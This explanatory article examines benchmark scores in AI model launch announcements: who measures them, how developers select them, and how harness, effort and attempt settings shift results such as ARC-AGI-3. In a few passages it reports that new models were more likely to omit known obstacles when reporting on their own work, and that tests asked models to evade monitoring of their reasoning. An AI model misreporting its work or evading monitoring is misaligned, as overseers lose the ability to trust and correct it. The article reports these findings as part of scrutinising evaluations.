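# Capability numbers in AI model launch announcements, and why image generators publish fewer of them

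## Launch announcements and the documents that accompany them

When a company releases an artificial intelligence (AI) model, it usually publishes a launch announcement, a post on its website that describes the model, gives its price, and reports scores from tests of what it can do. Journalists, customers and researchers often treat those scores as the state of the art. Announcements of text models can include dozens of scores. Announcements of image generators, which produce or edit pictures, tend to include fewer, and some include no quality scores. To judge either kind of announcement, readers need to know which documents come out with a model, who writes them, and where their numbers come from.

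### The documents of a launch

| Document | Who writes it | Numbers it usually holds |
|---|---|---|
| Launch announcement | The developer, for the public and customers | Headline capability scores, comparisons with rival models, speed, price |
| Model card or system card | The developer, for specialists | Results of hazard and safeguard tests, rates of known faults |
| Technical report | The developer's researchers | Longer tables of capability scores, details of design and training |
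| Developer documentation | The developer, for programmers | Prices, input limits, exact version names |
| Leaderboard entry | An outside organization, at launch or later | Scores from tests that the organization ran, rank, measured cost and speed |

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, has most of the usual parts. It opens with three scores: 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (hard mathematics), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (abstract reasoning) and 100% on ExploitBench (turning known software flaws into working attacks). Praise from customers follows. Near the end, it gives forty rows of scores for Astra and up to five other models, then footnotes on how OpenAI ran the tests. It also lists the price, which is $10 per million tokens (short chunks of text) of input and $50 per million of output. The following week, OpenAI published a second post for business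 buyers, also titled *GPT‑6 Astra*.

Some announcements open with feats rather than scores, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) does. Among other things, the models helped design three working electronic devices and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (put it into a form that a computer can check) in 30 hours. A feat is good evidence that a model can do something at least once, with whatever help the engineers gave it, but it doesn't show how often the model fails, as a score on a fixed set of tasks does.

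OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026, the day it released both models. The launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, has sections on professional outputs, computer use, code style, price, cybersecurity and safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) instead has headings on biological and chemical capabilities, AI self-improvement, safeguards and threat modeling. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI sets these thresholds itself and decides whether a model has reached them. The unflattering results are also in the card. For instance, both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their own work.

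These documents have no standard name. Google issued a separate "Safety & Security Report" for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which covers much the same ground as a system card and has sections on safety testing by outsiders. The split between capability scores in the announcement and hazards in the card is not strict either. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, found no safety benchmarks in the 2025 announcements they studied, but the 2026 GPT-6 Astra post has a table on whether the model stays within what its users have authorized. Most of the rows in that table are internal OpenAI tests.

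Longer documents are not always more exact. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 against a checklist for chemical and biological hazard tests. All three developers gave some of the details on the checklist, many details were reported inconsistently, and a few were missing from all three developers' reports.

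Some launches include a technical report, which has the form of a research paper. Developer documentation shows which model a score belongs to. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026), published on launch day, lists the exact names programmers use to call the two new models through OpenAI's API (the channel that connects other people's software to the model). These names matter because one product name can cover several versions. According to a footnote in the GPT-6 Astra post, the scores for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, belong to the version in the API and in OpenAI's work tools, and the version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations is "slightly different".

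Leaderboard entries come from outside the company. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests each new model and combines the results into an "Intelligence Index". Its entry for Anthropic's new model, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, lists a score of 65, the highest of 74 models. At the top effort setting, Fable 5.2 also took about 44 minutes and $26.54 per task, making it the second slowest and the most expensive of the 73 models with such figures. Anthropic's announcement had stressed output up to 30% faster than the previous version's, at a lower price. Both accounts can be right, because Anthropic was comparing the model with its predecessor rather than with all the models on the leaderboard.

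### Benchmarks, and who runs them

People use benchmarks to compare models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. There are two main ways of scoring.

Some benchmarks have an answer key. GPQA Diamond is a set of multiple-choice science questions, 47% of them on chemistry, 43% on physics and 10% on biology. The questions are meant to be ones that experts can answer and that other people cannot answer with an easy web search. A program compares the model's choices with the correct ones, and the score is the percentage that match. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0%. In SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, the answer key is a set of small test programs that run the model's code and check the results. Scores of this kind have a maximum, and they stop distinguishing between models as they approach it. All six models in OpenAI's table score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond.

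Other tasks, such as writing an essay, making a picture or building a game, have no single correct answer, so people compare the outputs of several models and judge which are better. In AA-3D, a test of this kind from Artificial Analysis, models build interactive 3D scenes and human graders rate them. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 1318 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1271. Ratings on such scales usually come from many side-by-side choices between two outputs. They are not scores out of a fixed total, and a model's rating is meaningful only relative to those of the other models in the same pool.

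Some comparisons are much less formal. Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle and puts the unscored results in a grid, where readers can compare them for themselves.

It also matters who measured a score. A first-party result is one that the model's developer measured and published, and a third-party result is one that somebody else measured. The launch of GPT-6.2 produced both within a day. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Artificial Analysis also found a gain of five points on its general index. On its coding index, however, it found no gain for Astra and a three-point loss for Sol, although OpenAI's summary of the launch promised better coding. The two organizations used different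 tests, so their results don't contradict each other, but a reader with only the announcement would not have known about the coding results from Artificial Analysis.

It is easy to misjudge which side of the line a number falls on, because neither the author of the test nor the place of publication decides the matter:

- The software company Cognition built the coding benchmark FrontierCode. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on it, with a message to the model that OpenAI had written, so the resulting 64.5% is a first-party result on an outsider's test.
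- OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra includes the Artificial Analysis index. That row holds third-party results inside a company post, and it is one of the rows where Astra trails: 61.2 against 65.7 for Claude Fable 5.1.
- OpenAI also ran Anthropic's models on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, and reported 58.1% for Fable 5.1 against 63.4% for Astra. For Anthropic's model this is, by definition, a third-party result. The third party was a direct competitor.

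So "third-party" does not mean disinterested. It means only that the developer did not grade its own model.

### Models that read images and models that make them

Two quite different kinds of model deal with pictures, and their test results say nothing about each other.

An image-understanding model, such as Claude Fable 5.2, takes images as input and answers in text. Benchmarks for this skill can have an answer key. MMMU consists of college-level questions with images, in subjects from engineering to art. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can find the right button or menu in a screenshot. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on it, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

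An image generator produces or edits images, usually from a written request. A request for a watercolor of a harbor has many acceptable results, so scoring relies much more on comparing images.

One product can both read images and draw them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page lists Gemini for building agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves), Nano Banana to "create and edit detailed images", and Gemini Omni to "create anything from anything". ChatGPT users can likewise have one OpenAI model read a photograph and another draw a picture. A launch post for such a product may therefore include excellent image scores that measure only how well it reads images. The ScreenSpot-Pro figure, for example, is not evidence of how well any model draws. Willison's pelicans are a borderline case because the language model writes code that a browser turns into a drawing. The model's output is still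 text, and the test mostly measures how well it can plan a picture in code.

### How company posts became the first report

Researchers long announced new models' results in peer-reviewed papers. Baack and colleagues argue that press releases and company blog posts have since mostly replaced papers as the main way to establish and compare what models can do. By 2024, companies were taking benchmark scores from each other's posts. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* describes how Anthropic, when it announced Claude 3 Opus, compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4 using scores from OpenAI's release post of March 2023. OpenAI had improved GPT-4 in the meantime, and the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had scores.

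Speed probably explains much of the move. The leading AI conferences take five to six months from the submission deadline to publication. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra after eleven weeks, so a conference paper about the first model would have come out after it had been replaced.

Reporters depend on launch posts because little else is available on launch day. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, covered the GPT-6 Astra launch for VentureBeat within hours, using launch materials that OpenAI had supplied in advance and remarks from a closed briefing. The next day, The Next Web (2026) was less enthusiastic about OpenAI's talk of artificial general intelligence and pointed readers to OpenAI's published benchmarks as "the more concrete evidence".

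Chan observes that people use launch numbers to decide which company is ahead and often which model to use. Even researchers who study the quality of benchmarks draw on launch documents. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) took part of its list of benchmarks from the release reports of five developers, keeping those that at least two of the five had cited. On launch day, officials and everyone else have to rely mostly on the developer's own results, because few outsiders have had time to test the model.

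Developers publish few of these results after launch, so waiting for more does not help much. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) covers developers' own tests for harms such as unfair treatment of social groups. It reports 1,302 results released with the model and only 191 released later. The later results tended to be more thorough, but fairness results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after the model, when they were less useful to anyone choosing a model.

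### Questions to put to a launch number

Chan thinks the specific scores in announcements are almost always correct, and that the problem is the larger claims companies base on them. If so, checking a launch number mostly means finding out what it measures. The five questions below cover most of that check, with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 as the example.

1. Which test is it? ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar environments, where it has to work out what to do, and do it efficiently. A high score is evidence of that skill. It is much weaker evidence about, say, drafting contracts.
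2. Who chose it? OpenAI did, and gave it a place in the opening lines. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, appears only in the tables at the end.
3. How did they run it? OpenAI used its own software around the model and changed two settings, which according to a footnote match real use better and do not target this test. Every score in the tables is also the best that a model reached at any effort setting.
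4. What did they compare it with? The table has 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and blanks for the other three models, Fable 5.1 among them. The footnote about changed settings mentions only Astra, so some of the jump from 7.8% may come from the settings and not from the model.
5. Who checked it? The post quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, the body behind the benchmark, who reports that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels. That is real outside support, in a quotation that OpenAI picked. The 63.9% on "Internal Database Migration Tasks" in the same post has no such backing, and outsiders cannot rerun a test that OpenAI keeps to itself.

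## Which results companies choose to publish

Companies almost certainly test a new model on more benchmarks than they report in its launch announcement. Baack and colleagues studied this selection for 2025. They recorded by hand every benchmark named in the launch announcements for 139 model releases by eleven developers, seven from the United States and Europe (the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and four from China (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). They excluded model cards, technical documentation and research papers because they wanted to know what developers tell the general public. The resulting dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, contains 231 benchmarks.

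### What developers cited in 2025

Of the 139 announcements, 27 named no benchmark, and the other 112 shared few. Of the benchmarks named, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) each appeared in only one release. Readers can't compare scores on those 89 across announcements. A developer may publish rivals' scores next to its own, but it also decides how to obtain them.

Even the most popular tests were missing from most announcements. AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition for school students, appeared in 46.8% of them. The tenth most cited benchmark, MMMLU, appeared in 24.5%, and the fifteenth, HMMT 2025, in 16.0%. These percentages are probably out of 94 announcements, since all three then correspond to whole numbers, which they don't with a total of 112 or 139. Baack and colleagues merged different sizes of the same model, which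 would explain the smaller total.

Western and Chinese developers also favored different benchmarks. Baack and colleagues ranked benchmarks by the square root of (number of developers × number of releases), so that a single developer with many releases could not push a benchmark to the top.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Rank, Western developers | Rank, Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 1 | 8 |
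| MMMU | College-level questions with images | 2 | 30 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 3 | 3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Programming tasks | 5 | 5 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 6 | 1 |
| MMMLU | General knowledge in many languages | 8 | 45 |

Developers increasingly write their own benchmarks. Thirty-six of the benchmarks came wholly or partly from a developer that then used them on its own model, and 19 of those dated from 2025. OpenAI cited ten of its own. Across all the benchmarks, 43.9% of authors worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%.

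Criticism of a benchmark seemed to have little effect on whether developers cited it. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and found that about 29% had answers that conflicted with peer-reviewed literature. More than 60% of the year's mentions of that benchmark came after the review, but around half would have come in those months anyway, so the figure isn't evidence that the benchmark's flaws attracted developers.

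Developers don't agree on what the tests measure either. The researchers who built LiveCodeBench describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that cited it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning. xAI first called it coding and later "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Alibaba has classed it as instruction following, "post-training" (the later stages of training) and "text". A reader who compares two companies' "reasoning" scores may therefore be comparing a programming test with a mathematics test, so the benchmark's name is a better guide than the heading above it.

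GPQA Diamond has a similar problem. Developers use it as a general measure of knowledge and reasoning, but its designers wanted hard questions for experiments on how people can supervise a model that knows more than they do.

Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks now serve less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices" for telling a story of progress. Their counts fit that conclusion but don't establish it. The dataset records which tests developers cited, but not which ones they ran and left out. It also mixes models that produce text, code, images, audio and video. An audio model needs different tests from a chatbot, so some of the fragmentation is harmless. The researchers acknowledge that their data cover a single year and so cannot show year-to-year trends. They also acknowledge that only one of them sorted the benchmarks into categories, although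 the others reviewed the result. The paper is also inconsistent about which benchmark was cited most, giving AIME 2025 in the results and GPQA Diamond in the discussion.

### Ways of selecting

The long table and detailed footnotes in the GPT-6 Astra post of September 2026 help show how companies choose which results to publish.

The simplest method is to leave out tests on which the model got worse. Outsiders can rarely catch this, because they would notice a missing row only if the test was in an earlier announcement. In OpenAI's table, 38 of the 40 rows have scores for both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra does better in all 38. But at least one worse result is missing from the table. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI writes that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, based on tests that asked the models to evade monitoring. The post describes this finding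 in words, and the details are in the system card.

The table also has no row for GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work, as EconoTimes (2026) noted in an article on Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results. Astra may have done badly on it, or OpenAI may have stopped finding the test useful, and outsiders can't tell these explanations apart.

A company also chooses which rivals to include in its table. In 13 of the 40 rows, OpenAI compared Astra only with its own earlier model or with no other model. Only seven rows have a score for all six models. Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's newest model at the time, has no score in 23 rows, including all three under computer use, although OpenAI calls Astra the world's best model for using a computer in the post.

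One of the blanks in OpenAI's table is Fable 5.1's score on the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, where Astra has 67.0 and Claude Opus 5 has 68.1. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated September 3, reports that Fable 5.1 led that index with 70. Leaving out that score made Astra appear about one point behind the leader instead of three.

This may not have been deliberate. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) puts the November release two months after Fable 5.1, so Fable 5.1 was very new when Astra came out, and OpenAI may not have had time to collect its scores. Some of OpenAI's other choices favored Anthropic. On two tests, it gave Fable the scores of Mythos, which is the same model with fewer safeguards and so less likely to refuse a task.

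Developers have even more control when they build their own tests. OpenAI labels eight of the forty rows as internal, including "Internal Design Tasks" and "Internal Data Science Tasks". It also built a ninth test, a version of ExploitBench that uses software flaws from June to August 2026, because Astra might have seen older flaws during training, which would inflate its score on the public version. Astra scored 39.0% on the new flaws, compared with 100% on the public version. The two sets may differ in difficulty, and OpenAI warns that some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit fully under the test's rules, but OpenAI's version is probably the more informative test.

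Finally, developers move on to new tests as models approach the maximum score on old ones. Of the benchmarks that developers cited in 2025, 71.9% had come out in the previous three years, and all twelve that tested strategic planning came out in 2025. The GPT-6 Astra table includes only two of the 15 most popular benchmarks of 2025, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, so a reader comparing Astra with a model from early 2025 will find few tests reported in both announcements.

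Some tests change but keep the same name. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. By mid-November, Artificial Analysis was using version 5, on which the same model scored about 57. A reader who compared GPT-6 Astra's September score with GPT-6.2 Astra's November score would see a gain of about one point, but the gain on a single version was five points.

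### How much selection can add

A company can make its model look better than an equally good competitor by choosing which results to publish. Suppose it tests both models on 20 benchmarks, and chance alone puts its own model slightly ahead or behind on each. Suppose also that the differences follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two thirds of them are smaller than 2 points in either direction. The company then publishes the 8 results that most favor its model.

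The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The next seven are at 1.41, 1.13, 0.92, 0.75, 0.59, 0.45 and 0.31. The average of all eight is 0.93 standard deviations, or 1.9 points with a standard deviation of 2 points. The announcement therefore shows an average lead of about 1.9 points for a model that is no better than its rival. On the 12 unpublished tests, the model trails by 1.2 points on average.

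| Tests published, out of 20 | Average lead between two equal models |
|---|---|
| All 20 | 0 |
| Best 16 | 0.7 points |
| Best 12 | 1.2 points |
| Best 8 | 1.9 points |
| Best 4 | 2.7 points |

Selection adds the same number of points whether or not the models are equal. If the company's model is really 1 point worse on every test, the best 8 results still show it ahead by 0.9 points on average.

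Some differences between models are real rather than due to chance. One model may be stronger in law and another in physics. Publishing only the best results exaggerates a model's lead in this case too. If two models are equal overall but their real strengths differ from test to test with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best 8 of 20 results for one model show an average lead of 4.6 points. An outsider could reproduce all eight scores, and the claim that the model is better in general would still be false.

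The example is close to a worst case because it assumes that the company looks at all the results and picks purely by how good they look. It is most useful for judging small leads. Selection could easily produce Astra's lead of 74.1% to 73.8% over Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on the programming test DeepSWE, but not its lead of 64.6% to 52.6% over Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench Science, at least with chance differences of 2 points. The same reasoning applies when a company privately tries several versions of a model on Arena, the blind-voting leaderboard, and publishes only the best one's rating.

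### The launches of November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol eight days later. Some of the results that OpenAI put forward appear in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026):

| Test | What OpenAI reported | In the GPT-6 Astra table of September? |
|---|---|---|
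| Agents' Last Exam | Astra 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 above Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Astra 9 points above GPT-6 Astra, a new high | Yes |
| Vals Science Index | Astra at a new high | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Sol within 0.5 points of Astra | In an older version, 1.1 |
| LifeVal | Sol above GPT-6 Astra | No |

OpenAI also reported results on Harvey LAB-AA, a set of legal assignments that was not in the September table. Within eleven weeks, OpenAI had added three of these six tests to its selection and switched to a different version of a fourth.

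The comparisons also change from row to row. Astra is compared sometimes with its predecessor and sometimes with Fable 5.2, while Sol is compared with another OpenAI model in both of its rows. Most of the results also include a cost figure. OpenAI reported that Astra beat Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of Fable's cost, and that Sol nearly tied with Astra at about a fifth of Astra's cost. Cost matters to buyers, and it is also where OpenAI is strongest. In the November results from Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's models make up most of the cost frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both score and cost per task.

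Anthropic chose to publish a table of fourteen benchmarks for Fable 5.2, which Vonk says it posted on X within a minute of the first news of the model. Anthropic claims "a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences" in the summary of its launch post. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), written within the hour, reported new high scores on various third-party benchmarks.

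A week later, OpenAI said it believed GPT-6.2 Astra was the best model in the world for scientists. When Artificial Analysis ran both models, Astra led on Terminal-Bench-Science, which covers research workflows, and Fable 5.2 led on the hard questions of CritPt v2, which covers physics reasoning. Either company could therefore truthfully cite a science benchmark that its model wins.

Agents' Last Exam allows a direct comparison, because its public leaderboard includes both companies' models, though OpenAI noted that Fable 5.2's results leave out nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. Some other tests that both companies use are less comparable than they look, because changes in how a test is run can change a model's score. According to OpenAI's footnotes in September, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 used a modified version of BenchCAD and changed both the tasks and the grading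 of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. OpenAI used Claude scores from the official settings for OSWorld, but for BenchCAD it printed Anthropic's scores from the modified version next to its own.

An outside index is a better starting point than the companies' own selections for a comparison that also includes Google's Gemini 4. On version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra (about 62) and Gemini 4 Carbon (60). Artificial Analysis ran all three models on the same tests, and none of the companies chose which results to average.

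### Social impacts

Some subjects are missing from nearly everyone's selection. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* looked for results in seven areas:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content
- unequal performance for different groups of people
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the labor of the people who prepare data and moderate content

The researchers gathered 186 reports that developers published with their models, and 183 sources from after release. Of the later sources, 152 came entirely from outsiders, 13 entirely from developers, and 18 from developers who tested both their own models and other companies'. The researchers scored the detail in each source using a standard scheme so that they could compare them. They also interviewed people at companies and nonprofits that develop models.

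Developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. Outsiders with access to a model can check whether it writes worse answers about some groups than others, but only the developer knows where the training data came from, what the training cost, and who moderated the content and on what terms. In the interviews, developers said such disclosures get low priority unless they help sell the model or a regulation requires them.

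The GPT-6 Astra table fits this pattern. It has six rows on whether the model behaves as its users intend, more than Baack and colleagues found in any 2025 announcement, but none on bias or energy use. OpenAI sells Astra as an agent that people can trust with their work, so good behavior is a selling point, unlike energy use.

### The case for selecting

Companies have legitimate reasons to publish only some of their results. No announcement could sensibly include 231 benchmarks, and a business that wants a model to prepare slides has little use for a competition mathematics score. OpenAI's September post focused on computer use, professional work, coding and science, and most of the rows in the table belong to one of these areas.

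OpenAI also published unfavorable results. Astra is behind in five of the 27 table rows that include a score from another company's model. Astra leads on all five tests that OpenAI chose for the top of the post, but five rows picked at random from the 27 would also have contained no losing rows about one time in three. The selection is therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI chose those tests to flatter Astra.

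Dropping saturated tests is also reasonable. On ARC-AGI-1, all five models with a score in OpenAI's table have either 97.5% or 98.5%, so a buyer learns almost nothing from that row. But dropping these tests makes it harder to follow progress over several years, or to compare a leading model with a cheap one that has not yet reached the maximum.

Another defense is that the fuller results are in the model card, which is largely true for safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), made-up answers and deception, as well as tests by two outside evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The worse result on monitoring has one paragraph in the launch post and a 27-page section in the card. The defense is weaker for capabilities, because most of the card's headings concern safety, so it is unlikely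 to include a mathematics or programming score that the announcement left out. The defense fails for social impacts, because the 186 developer reports in that study already included model cards and system cards.

Any of these reasons is easier to believe when the company states it next to the missing score. OpenAI does this for three tests in biology and medicinal chemistry, where a footnote explains that the Fable models have no scores because they refuse most of the questions. Most of the other blanks in the table have no explanation.

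## How test settings and chance move a score

A benchmark score depends on how the test was run as well as on the model. Developers put most of these details in footnotes, but they can determine which model ranks first. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026 with software adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% with the benchmark's standard software, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher with the standard software, at 79%, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

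### Two ways to run ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small two-dimensional games. On each turn the model gets a 64×64 grid of colors and a set of legal moves, and it has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and for each level it used the median number of actions among those who finished as the human baseline (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored about 48%.

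Testers call the software around a model a harness. In ARC-AGI-3, the harness passes each grid to the model, sends the model's move back to the game, and controls what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much. The researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8%, and they found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

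OpenAI then ran Sol with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarizes old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize now reports two kinds of result. Its Standard harness is the same for every model and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. These are its results for GPT-6 Astra in September, on games that ARC Prize does not publish:

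| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

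The harness affected Astra's score more than the effort setting did. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort, and the run cost less.

In November, the leading models ranked in opposite orders on the two harnesses. ARC Prize's *Results* page has a single column for ARC-AGI-3, with 100.00% for GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Fable 5.2. Fable's 97.72% is so far above its 79% that it almost certainly comes from an adapter run as well.

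| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The standard figures measure how well each model plays through the same minimal interface, including how well it takes notes for itself, while the adapter figures measure how well it plays with the memory features its developer offers customers. The 100% is the relevant figure for a programmer building on OpenAI's API with those features turned on, while a researcher comparing models under equal conditions needs the 79% and 70.3%. Neither pair supports the claim that one model is simply better at ARC-AGI-3.

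Equal conditions are not necessarily fair, though. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, so the standard harness removes something they normally rely on. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose API settings that are open to all users and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, but not harnesses made to solve the benchmark. He concedes that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if the developer clearly reports the settings and the cost.

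In September, OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Astra's score came from an adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) points out the mismatch and admits that the outlet's own launch coverage had repeated the comparison without a caveat. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

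### The rest of the footnotes

The number of attempts can affect a score as much as the harness. Willison noted at launch that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does. Under this rule, a task normally counts as solved if any of the four attempts succeeds. A model with a 70% chance of solving each task on each attempt would get the same score, because it would fail all four attempts only 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). If the attempts are independent, Astra's success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from about 70% to 99.2%. The four-attempt score may matter to a user who checks every answer and can try again, but most users need the average single-attempt score.

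Testers can also combine attempts by different models. Zeng and colleagues built a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, and reached 99% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 played first, then Claude Fable 5 replayed every game on which Opus had scored below 80, and the researchers kept the higher score for each game. They disclose this rule, but the 99% is a combined score for the two models.

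Reasoning effort explains one change that OpenAI made to its September announcement. According to The Next Web, the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the published post has 99.9%. ARC Prize measured those scores at max and high effort, so OpenAI probably switched to the higher-scoring run. OpenAI also raised an ExploitBench score for GPT-5.6 Sol from 5.5% to 11.5%, using an effort level that it does not sell. ARC Prize explains in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that it ran Opus on ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort because the testing window was short, so the model might have scored above its 30.2% at another setting.

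Tools change what a test measures. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run its own code, the model wrote a maze solver for one game and then added modules for combat and moving guards. The human players had no such tools, and ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A model with web access may also find the test's answers online.

Harnesses also affect scores on older tests. The research group Epoch AI found that switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. On GPQA Diamond, one model scored between 74% and 80% depending on the configuration. Epoch AI found even larger differences between companies that host the same openly available model. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond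 through some hosts and below 40% through others. Some hosts returned empty or shortened answers, or allowed less text than they advertised.

A score also depends on which tasks it covers. OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini. A model that solves 334 of 477 tasks scores 70.0%, but its score on all 500 could be anything from 66.8% to 71.4%. ARC Prize avoids this ambiguity by counting unfinished tasks as wrong, a rule it states on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Public and hidden tasks can also give different results. With the same official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.8% on the hidden ones. The Decoder mixed two sets of games and two harnesses when it compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. OpenAI reported Sol's score on the public games with its own settings, while ARC Prize's verified scores,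 such as Opus 5's, are for the hidden games.

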